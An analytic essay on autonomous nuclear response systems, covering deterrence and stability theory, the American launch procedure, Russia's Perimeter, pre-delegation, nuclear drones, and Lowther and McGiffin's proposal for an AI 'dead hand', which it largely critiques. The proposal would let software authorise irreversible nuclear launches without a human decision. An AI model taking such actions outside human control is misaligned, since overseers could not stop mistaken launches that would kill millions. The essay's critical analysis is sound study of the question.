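# Autonomous nuclear deterrence and response systems: the arguments against them and their escalation risks

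## How nuclear deterrence works and how a launch is decided

An autonomous nuclear response system can, once activated, launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The Soviet Union came closest to having one with Perimeter, a Cold War system. In the United States, a launch still requires an order from the president. Most people who write about autonomous response consider it dangerous or unacceptable, while a minority think automatic retaliation could help prevent a war. Both groups rely on a few ideas from nuclear strategy and assume a launch procedure that gives a national leader only minutes to decide.

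### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking one's own country or an ally by threatening to strike back. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) distinguish it from compellence, which means forcing an adversary to do something it does not wish to do, such as withdrawing an army. Compellence is harder to automate because somebody has to judge whether the adversary has done enough, whereas deterrence only requires that it not attack. Geist and Lohn give two reasons why American and Soviet officials were not inclined to hand launch decisions to computers: automatic retaliation did not solve harder strategic problems such as this one, and leaders wanted to keep the decision for themselves.

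During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an all-out attack. Geist and Lohn describe this mutual assured destruction as a condition rather than a strategy, since both sides hoped to escape it. Ronald Reagan called for a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme. Mutual assured destruction also did little to deter anything short of an all-out attack. If the Soviet army had invaded western Europe, an American president who relied on it alone would have had to choose between giving in and starting a general nuclear war, and Soviet leaders might well have doubted that any president would choose war. American strategists therefore developed assured retaliation, the threat of a response scaled to the provocation. Allies were harder to convince than the Soviet Union; Denis Healey,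 a British defence minister, reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent.

All of these threats depend on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Missile silos are at fixed locations, so they became vulnerable as warheads grew more accurate. The United States, Russia and China responded by putting weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. A mobile launcher can drive away while the warhead aimed at it is still in flight. RAND calculated that an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover a single launcher.

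Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Many writers call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe an American network of more than 250 components that grew piece by piece from the 1950s. It has to meet an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. Cortino and Murphy see these as opposed outcomes that the system has to balance. Automatic retaliation is a way to make the "always" requirement easier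 to meet, but its critics think it increases the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability exists when adversaries have no significant incentive to act provocatively, above all to strike first. Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds, which cover different lengths of time.

- First-strike stability concerns the attack out of the blue. It exists when no state can carry out such an attack without significant fear of devastating retaliation.
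- Crisis stability concerns a confrontation already under way, like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, and whether leaders can keep it from escalating.
- Arms race stability concerns long-term competition. It exists when neither side's forces contain an inequality that the other could exploit.

A state can improve one kind of stability and damage the others. A large, automatic nuclear response to any nuclear attack is close to ideal for first-strike stability, and Geist and Lohn say that overwhelming, automatic retaliation from secure forces is the best deterrent to a surprise attack. But in a crisis, when leaders feel they cannot back down and both sides are moving nuclear forces to show resolve, they call large automatic retaliation "a recipe for disaster". A single limited strike, perhaps meant as a warning, would bring the full response, and no one could hold it back to see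 whether the other side would stop. Automatic retaliation may also feed an arms race, because a rival can mistake secure retaliatory forces for a first-strike threat or a doomsday machine.

Other writers define strategic stability more narrowly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines it as a situation in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. An automatic system might count as stabilising almost by definition in this sense, provided that no adversary could hack or deceive it. The objection to such a system arises only when crisis stability is also considered. A claim that automation helps or harms "stability" therefore means little unless its author specifies which kind.

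### From a warning to a launch

More is publicly known about the American procedure than about most others. It begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile mid-flight and reinforce the satellite data.

The next step is assessment, part of which software already does. According to SIPRI (2024), early-warning systems use rule-based programs, which follow rules set by their developers, to identify a launch and its trajectory. They then send the result to human operators for validation. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies try to confirm the attack from more than one source.

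If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference call with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, these officials present their assessment of the attack and explain the options, and the president may consult allies if the situation allows. The president alone decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not to the chain of command. Officers can ask whether an order is lawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

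To order a launch, the president uses the "football", a case that a military aide always carries nearby and that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if time permits, ask US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. Codes on a card known as the "biscuit" prove the president's identity. According to Brookings (2020), the secretary of defense or another official would then generally verify that the order came from the president. This check does not assess whether the order is wise.

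Strategic Command then sends the order to the launch crews, who verify it themselves and fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) cites the analyst Bruce Blair, who said that submarines would fire in 15 minutes and that the order could not be reversed. Only one person in this sequence decides, but several others look at the evidence or authenticate the command, and an autonomous system would do without some or all of them.

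The time available to respond depends on where the attack comes from. Long-range missiles launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half as long. To retaliate before the attack damages American weapons or, worse, the command system, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch within that time. Mechanical and administrative work would take up some of it, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. This estimate is unofficial, but even a generous reading of it leaves little time for doubt or discussion, and a submarine attack would leave even less.

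### Launching under attack or waiting

The ten-minute limit applies only if the United States intends to fire after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy its forces. This option is called launch under attack, though some writers use "launch on warning" to mean much the same thing. The alternative, which strategists call riding it out, is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

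Cold War planners wanted the prompt launch option because they feared a massive Soviet attack with little warning. Its defenders argue that it gives the president more choices and so strengthens deterrence. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that a president is unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out Russian attack and can always wait for better information. Critics answer that the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have time to find out whether a warning was real.

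A state that waits for an attack to land before retaliating must accept nuclear explosions on its own territory, and it can wait only if its forces and commanders would survive. The United States has bombers that can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, although the forces remain ready for it. She also describes a compromise, "decide under attack", in which the president would choose to retaliate while the missiles were in flight but order the military to hold fire until a set later time. She doubts that the military would adopt it, because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

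Other states may feel less able to wait. Geist and Lohn point to Russia's Sarmat, a large missile based in silos that, on their own, would be unlikely to survive a pre-emptive attack. They see Russia's choices as tantamount to a launch-under-attack posture, which could put its leaders under great pressure to fire first in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues more broadly that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. If that is right, the states with the most reason to want automatic retaliation are those whose arsenals or leaders an enemy might destroy in a first strike.

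### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, divides the mechanisms behind it into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental ones.

Deliberate escalation is a step a leader takes knowing it will raise the stakes. In one scenario RAND gave to Geist and Lohn's workshop participants, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to persuade India to withdraw an invading army.

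Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but doesn't expect its adversary to see the act as escalatory. For example, a government might send missile submarines to sea to show resolve, and its adversary might think it is preparing to attack. A perfectly reliable machine would not protect against this, because the submarines would already be following their orders exactly.

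Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, which might have led to war if the officer on duty had believed the report.

According to a commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This should ease concern about some of the more alarming scenarios. It is less reassuring about autonomous response, because the historical record comes from a world in which policymakers had to give that authorisation.

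### The main authors

Geist and Lohn's paper reports expert opinion from three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040, and adds analysis. RAND held the workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. The participants agreed that AI could badly weaken strategic stability but disagreed about how, and some thought that better warning or advice might make war less likely.

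In a chapter of Boulanin's volume, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, weighs the possible benefits of automation in nuclear command against its dangers. He concludes that the greatest risk may come from faster conventional war.

James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is a book on nuclear strategy and risk in the digital age. SIPRI cites it among the studies that identify ways AI could strengthen early warning, nuclear command, delivery systems and conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces.

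Frank Sauer, of the Bundeswehr University Munich, wrote another chapter in the same volume. In 2017 he published an article with Jürgen Altmann on autonomous weapons and strategic stability. His work is mostly about conventional weapons and how they could set off a nuclear crisis. He also recommends policy more openly than the other authors discussed here, calling for promises not to use nuclear weapons first and a lower alert status for those weapons.

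## What counts as an autonomous nuclear response system

Computers already do much of the work between a missile warning and a launch, and most of that work causes little controversy. Whether a system counts as an autonomous nuclear response system depends on which function the machine performs, whether a person must act between its activation and a launch, and whether a person can stop the launch. Several systems that journalists call doomsday machines do not fit this definition. Russia's Perimeter probably does not fit it either, though the evidence has gaps.

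### What the machine does

Nuclear forces have long used automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, find it in early warning, targeting, launch control and the weapons themselves.

- **Warning.** Sensors and software detect an attack and track it.
- **Recommendation.** A program assesses the situation and advises leaders. The KGB developed one called VRYAN, which tracked the balance of forces between the superpowers and would tell Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first.
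- **Authorisation.** Someone with the authority to do so decides to use nuclear weapons.
- **Launch.** Equipment carries the order to the forces and fires the missiles. An American network that came online in 1968 could keep transmitting an order after an attack had destroyed the command centres, but a person had to start it.
- **Guidance.** The weapon steers itself to its target, as ballistic missiles have always done.

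Only automating authorisation creates an autonomous response system. Automating the other functions can still be dangerous. After the Cold War, for instance, Russia stopped aiming its missiles at the United States in peacetime, but Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that a missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target. An accidental launch could therefore start a nuclear war. In that case, the software would pick the target but have no part in the decision to launch.

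### Who can act, and who can stop it

Writers on military automation describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and carries it out. With a human in the loop, nothing fires until a person decides to fire. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the system, at least for a time. Horowitz and colleagues call human-on-the-loop operation "supervised autonomy" and unsupervised operation "full autonomy".

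A system with a human on the loop still meets the definition. Suppose a computer will launch missiles in 30 minutes unless an officer enters a code. The officer can prevent the launch but does not have to approve it. A simple test is whether the system will launch if nobody makes a decision after it is activated. The power to stop a launch makes such a system safer, but only if somebody is alive, in contact and well enough informed to use it. That is unlikely after an attack that has killed the government, which is when the system is meant to retaliate.

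It makes sense to count a system as autonomous if a computer sends out a valid launch order, even when a human crew fires the missiles. The crew would check the codes to confirm that the order was authentic and then turn the keys, but it has no authority to judge whether the order is right, so nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons.

Activating an autonomous system is a human decision, but it differs from ordering a strike. A leader who orders a strike knows, or believes, that an attack is happening, while one who activates the system approves a strike that may or may not follow, in circumstances that nobody can yet see. The definition depends on this difference, though a defender of automatic retaliation could argue that a leader who switches the system on has decided everything that matters. Under this definition, a system can be autonomous for a week during a crisis and inactive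 the rest of the time.

### A fixed rule is enough

The words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" cause some confusion. In a 2015 working paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz described a common usage that grades machines by complexity. On this scale, a tripwire or a mine is automatic because it gives one simple response to one input. An automated machine follows more elaborate rules, and people often reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves in ways that are hard to predict from their code. Many authors don't keep to this scale, and the 2019 paper uses "automated" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably.

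A nuclear response system does not have to be complex to count as autonomous. An engineer could build one around a single rule: launch if the system is on, detectors register nuclear explosions on national territory, and no contact with the leadership has been possible for 30 minutes. This needs no machine learning, and 1960s technology would have been enough to build it. The system would be merely automatic on the scale above, but it would still meet the definition.

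Horowitz and colleagues call such programs "first wave" AI. Human experts write the if-then rules, and the program applies them. These programs work well in predictable settings, which is why airliners and nuclear power plants use them, but badly in situations the experts did not foresee. Machine learning systems instead learn their behaviour from data, which brings other weaknesses. An adversary can craft false inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with its training data. Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but the definition doesn't depend on how good it is. A ban on "AI" in nuclear command could fail to cover a dead hand built from relays and pressure gauges, and it could cover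 a program that only sorts satellite photographs.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

The purest example of an autonomous nuclear response system is hypothetical. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device, deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Once running, the machine would need no human action, and nobody could intervene.

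Kahn's doomsday machine fits the definition except that it explodes in place instead of launching weapons. He used it to expose a problem in the theory of deterrence. He wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on all of these except controllability, and Kahn thought the lack of control ruled it out because a failure would kill too many people.

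Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* made the doomsday machine famous, and people have since used the name for all kinds of automatic retaliation. This is misleading because Herman Kahn's device would kill everyone and could not be called off, and an autonomous response system needs neither feature. A system that would fire one missile at one airbase, and that an officer could cancel at any moment, would still be autonomous.

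### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared decapitation, a strike that would kill them and cut their communications before they could respond. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, traced this fear to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

No Soviet operating manual is public. The best reconstructions come from Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, and from interviews with former Soviet officers. Podvig uses "Perimeter" narrowly, for a communication system built around command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Other writers use the name for the whole system for retaliating after the leadership is dead. The account below combines Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*,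 with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited.

1. The national leadership issues a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connects the links that make one possible. It also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, on certain conditions.
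2. Detectors register nuclear explosions on national territory. They apparently measure seismic shocks and other effects, and former officers also mention light, radiation and air pressure.
3. The equipment confirms that contact with the supreme commander and the General Staff's central command post has gone.
4. With these conditions met, the reserve command post can order a launch using its own codes.
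5. Command missiles take off and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where the nuclear missiles stand. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews.

Each condition guards against a failure in the others. A false radar warning would not be enough, because the detectors must register real explosions. If a single bomb went off by accident, the leaders would still be in contact and would make the decision themselves; according to Podvig, they might well have chosen not to retaliate. A broken telephone line would have no effect without explosions. And if the leaders had never issued the preliminary command, even a decapitation strike would not give the reserve post the power to launch. Podvig reports that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

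The sources disagree about the timing. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system would wait for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour and, if no order to halt arrived, would transfer authority to duty officers in a bunker. The magazine *Wired* gave another version, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes. There the waiting period applies only while the line to the General Staff still works, and if it passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the line is dead, the transfer is immediate. The *Wired* article drew on Valery Yarynich, who helped to build Perimeter, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

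In both versions, a person in a bunker decides whether to launch. It might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Nothing is launched unless that person decides to launch, so on this evidence Perimeter does not meet the definition. The machinery automates the transfer of authority and, after the decision, the sending of the order and the firing of the silo missiles. Some doubt remains, because Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have. An officer under strict orders to launch whenever the indicators light up would be closer to a member of a missile crew than to a decision-maker.

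### The automatic trigger

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another plan, which left the officer out. The supreme commander would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that he could cancel if the warning proved false and that retaliation would follow if he died. This plan does meet the definition, because it put a human on the loop and the missiles would launch unless he intervened.

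It is unclear whether anyone built it, because the men who should know contradict each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the US Department of Defense, records interviews with several of them. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

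Korobushin had told Hines and colleagues the opposite nine months earlier. According to their notes, he said that a system in place would automatically launch all the remaining missiles, even if every command centre and leader were gone. He said they could assume there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When they asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he answered that the system was not on and that its operators would activate it only in a crisis.

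Other testimony doesn't settle the matter. The blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the defence industry in the party's Central Committee, who described two ways of firing the command missiles. The central command could fire them directly, or the leaders could unblock a safety mechanism, after which the sensors alone would control the launch. General Andrian Danilevich and others, however, said that the Soviet Union investigated a dead hand and perhaps developed it, but never put it into operation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such denials refer only to a fully automatic version.

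The records of the Surikov and Korobushin interviews are summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes, so their meaning may depend heavily on the interviewers' choice of words. Korobushin may partly have meant that no crew would need to press a button at the silos, which agrees with the other accounts, but his description of the sensors goes further. The Soviet documents Podvig describes deserve more weight. He writes that they show officials in the 1980s discussing an automatic mode that they would switch on in a "threatening period", and that they would tell the adversary they had done so. According to Podvig, the documents also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in this way. The chapter in his 2001 book gives as a reason the planners' concern that the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

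Good evidence shows that the Soviet Union built command missiles and set conditions under which a reserve post could use them, and that engineers proposed an automatic trigger. The only evidence that the trigger ever went into service is Korobushin's statements and, less clearly, Kataev's. None of these sources supports the popular picture of a computer always ready to end the world.

### Perimeter today

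Russian officials have said that Perimeter still works. Depp and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) cites a 2011 statement that it was "combat ready" and a 2018 statement that it had been "improved".

In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published evidence of large building works at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that houses a command bunker. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* gives the details in Romanian. Danwatch examined more than two million documents, in which the site is called Object 1335, and found that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military ordered more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for it and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. Danwatch's sources said the aim was to equip the site with a modern version of Perimeter, and many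 news organisations reported that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand.

Podvig disputes this reading, as The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) noted at the time. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), he accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade of the bunker. But he argues that Russia could not have reactivated a system it never deactivated, and that nothing in the evidence suggests a change in the principles of Russian command and control. He considers a command post that can survive an attack a normal part of any nuclear force. The purchases support his caution, because orders for steel and cable show that Russia wants the bunker to survive but not whether an officer inside it still has to give the launch order.

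### Officers who hold authority in advance

Perimeter resembles the much older practice of pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes officers in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s for several senior American commanders, in case an attack left no time to reach him. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of their missile submarines, who open them only if the government appears to have been destroyed.

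Pre-delegation does not meet the definition, because it moves the decision from the national leader to an officer. Its dangers include an officer misjudging the situation or acting without good reason. But an officer can notice that something looks wrong and hold back, which a rule in a computer can't do unless its designers foresaw the problem. The Soviet arrangement was a form of pre-delegation that added sensors and a communications check, so that the officers' authority would take effect only after explosions and a loss of contact.

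North Korea's position is less clear. A law its parliament adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers their command system. Some commentators took this as the announcement of a dead hand.

The text does not support such a firm conclusion. It describes no sensors, computers or launch equipment, and does not specify who or what would carry out the strike. Officers with standing orders could do so as well as a machine, and standing orders would be simpler for a state with a small arsenal and a leader who fears assassination. If "automatically" means that officers must fire without waiting for Kim, the law is a form of pre-delegation. If it means that a machine fires by itself, the system would meet the definition, but the law alone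 is not evidence that North Korea has such a machine. Kim may also benefit from leaving the question open, since an enemy planning to kill him would have to consider both possibilities.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed carriers

Russia's Poseidon, also known as Status-6, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that is autonomous in the ordinary sense, since it finds its own way to its target. Depp and Scharre describe it as reportedly a weapon for a second or third strike against the United States. It often appears beside Perimeter in lists of dangerous Russian systems, but it doesn't meet the definition when people launch it against a port, because they have already decided to use a nuclear weapon and the software only guides it. A cruise missile doesn't meet the definition for the same reason.

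Depp and Scharre separate one-way weapons from platforms that can return from a patrol, such as an uncrewed bomber. Firing a missile is a decision to strike, whereas a government might send out a recoverable drone to make a threat or to have it in position for a later order. The drone would then be carrying a nuclear weapon, with no person nearby, before anyone had decided to use it. It would be an autonomous response system if its software would attack after losing contact with home, but not if it needed a signal from a human commander first. Depp and Scharre say it is unclear how Russia intends to use Poseidon, and they do not report any such software.

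Horowitz and colleagues suggest several reasons why a state might want nuclear-armed drones. Uncrewed aircraft can stay up for a long time, which gives leaders another way to signal resolve, and drones that are hard to find could help a second-strike force survive. A regime that fears a coup could also use drones to reduce the number of crews it needs and keep its weapons in the hands of a few trusted people. Horowitz and colleagues weigh these benefits against the risk that an enemy hacks the drone or its operators lose control of it, leading to accidental or inadvertent escalation.

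Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms, even if the drone would not make the launch decision, because a drone could be lost with a nuclear weapon aboard. They cite a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact, and a secret reconnaissance drone that Iran obtained in 2011. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but this was not official policy when Depp and Scharre wrote.

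### Approving a machine's recommendation

The hardest case to classify, and the one a modern military is most likely to meet, is a program that analyses the warning data, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response, which a person then approves. Depp and Scharre ask whether the American requirement for a human in the loop would allow an official to hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to carry out a nuclear attack, or whether a human must first study the data and form a separate judgement.

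This is a decision-support system under the definition, because nothing happens without the president's approval. It remains one even if the president relies heavily on the program's advice, as people with automation bias do. But this classification depends on the person being able to refuse and having some basis for refusing. An official who sees only a verdict and a button, and has no access to the evidence or time to ask for it, is in much the same position as the missile crew that checks a code and turns its keys.

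## The case for automatic retaliation and the credibility of automated threats

Very few people who write about nuclear strategy want a machine to be able to launch nuclear weapons by itself. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that the United States might have to build such a system because new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They want it for defence, reasoning that nobody will attack if retaliation is certain.

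Automation might also help an aggressor, because a leader who has handed the launch decision to a computer may find it easier to frighten an opponent into giving way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament in *Delegating Destruction*. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous, but their results suggest that some governments might want one anyway.

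### The argument for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin's argument rests on three premises:

1. New weapons are shortening the time between the first warning of a nuclear attack and its arrival.
2. An attack may therefore kill the president, or be over, before the president can order retaliation.
3. An adversary that is certain of retaliation will not attack.

They conclude that a machine may have to detect the attack, choose the response and order it.

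Most of their article is about how warning times have shrunk. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and long-range missiles cut that to about half an hour. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer, Rich Moore, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They also list weapons that are hard to detect or predict. Some cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, and a Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container. Glide vehicles launch on a long-range missile and then manoeuvre, which can hide their target until the last few seconds. Lowther and McGiffin fear that an enemy would use some of these weapons to hit the command network first, leaving American leaders with broken communications and contradictory reports.

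The proposed AI system would do more than the Soviet Perimeter system, which passed on authority once the leadership was gone. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. When an attack came, the AI would select the matching response and order it.

Lowther and McGiffin are more tentative than their title suggests. They present the AI system as the last of four options. The other three are to build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, to adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and to station missiles close to adversaries so that they would be equally short of time and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea" and that a system able to learn would be hard to build, because it could not practice fighting a nuclear war. At one point they say that AI might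 relieve the time pressure "to a small degree". Their main complaint is that existing plans did not address the problem, and they do not insist that AI is the answer.

Their position was firmer about five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which cites the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. It also explains how the system would work. Soon after an election, the new president would go through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each, and staff would enter these choices into the system. In manual mode, the software would process the warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary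 so.

As a safeguard, several differently designed algorithms would have to produce matching assessments before the system passed one on, and a person would step in if the assessments differed. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, and to the existing practice of checking satellite warnings against radar.

Under the definition used here, manual mode is a decision-support system and automatic mode is an autonomous nuclear response system. Lowther and McGiffin's claim that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority is true only in manual mode. In automatic mode, software would judge whether an attack was under way and which of the president's scenarios it resembled, and missiles would launch based on that judgement.

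### Whether a faster launch would help

Several of the weapons on Lowther and McGiffin's list do not shorten the time available to respond. To hit within six minutes, a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound would have to be fired from within roughly 550 kilometres, and submarines can already fire ballistic missiles from that close. Most cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles, and underwater drones are slower still. These slower weapons are dangerous because sensors may miss them, and a faster computer cannot respond to an attack that no sensor has detected. Better sensors, or forces that don't depend on warning, would address that problem.

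If the warning arrives late, a quick launch would save only the American missiles still in their silos and get the order out while the command network still worked. It would not stop the warheads already in flight. Lowther and McGiffin count the deaths of many Americans as a consequence of waiting for the attack to land, but those people would die under an automatic system too, unless the threat of automatic retaliation had prevented the attack.

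Survivable submarines remove most of the need to retaliate quickly. The crew of a submarine that an attacker cannot find can retaliate an hour or a week later, so the attacker gains little by cutting the warning time to six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin partly accept this, writing that a deterrent built around the second strike might persuade an adversary that its new weapons gave it too little advantage to justify the risk. But they object that the change would be radical, since land-based missiles would have to move from silos to roads and railways, and that existing plans already cost $494 billion over ten years.

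That objection assumes that the land-based missiles have to survive. The United States already has submarines, and it was going to pay for new ones anyway. In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the original article, O'Brien (2019) put the total cost of modernising the land missiles, submarines and bombers at about $1 trillion over three decades.

Submarines do not guarantee retaliation, because their crews need a valid order and an attack on Washington might kill the people who could give one. They are also safe only while they are hard to find. Horowitz and colleagues point out that machine learning could help a state search large amounts of data for signs of submarines and mobile missiles, and that uncrewed vessels might one day follow submarines. They add that such methods have limits, because a disarming strike would need this information in real time. An attacker would also have to find every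 submarine at sea. If that ever became possible, Lowther and McGiffin's case for speed would be much stronger.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that nuclear states instead move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Automated launch systems are much less useful to a president who does not plan to launch within minutes.

### Dead, slow and unprepared leaders

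A state can prepare for the death of its leader without a machine, by naming successors or by pre-delegation, and a person will still make the decision. Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing about slowness. They say that American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. They call it "on-the-job training at its worst" for a president under attack to choose a response for the first time, by telephone, while aides rush the president to a bunker or an aircraft.

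But their own remedy for it, discussing the scenarios and practising the decision in peacetime, would leave a president better prepared even without automatic mode. Manual mode would also remind the president of choices made calmly beforehand. Automatic mode adds something only when the president is dead, out of contact or still undecided when time runs out.

A system that relies on a list of predicted attacks also requires the president to have foreseen the attack. Yet Lowther and McGiffin themselves warn that policymakers should expect adversaries to act unpredictably, citing Russia's invasion of Crimea, which neither the intelligence agencies nor outside experts predicted. The actual attack might well not be on the list, and the software would then pick the closest scenario. A programmer would have had to decide years earlier whether "closest" referred to the number of warheads, the targets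 or the enemy's apparent purpose. Lowther and McGiffin could correctly reply that a president with six minutes to spare would also be choosing from a short menu of prepared plans, but the president could decline to choose any of them.

The premise that certain retaliation deters is the strongest of the three, at least for an attack out of the blue, where Geist and Lohn agree with it. Schwartz and Horowitz, who are interested in where nuclear threats fail, also accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland. But a machine may add little certainty, because anyone planning to attack the United States already has to expect retaliation from its submarines. If automation raised the chance of retaliation from, say, 95 to 99 per cent, few attackers would change their minds, and the machine could launch by mistake at any time while it was on.

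### States that fear for their second strike

Extra certainty of retaliation is worth far more to a state that doubts it could retaliate at all. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to be the most willing to accept risky automation. They argue that automation is brittle and cannot react to events in their wider context as a person can. A government will tolerate those faults only if it thinks that going without automation would be worse, as it will if it fears that it could not otherwise answer a nuclear strike.

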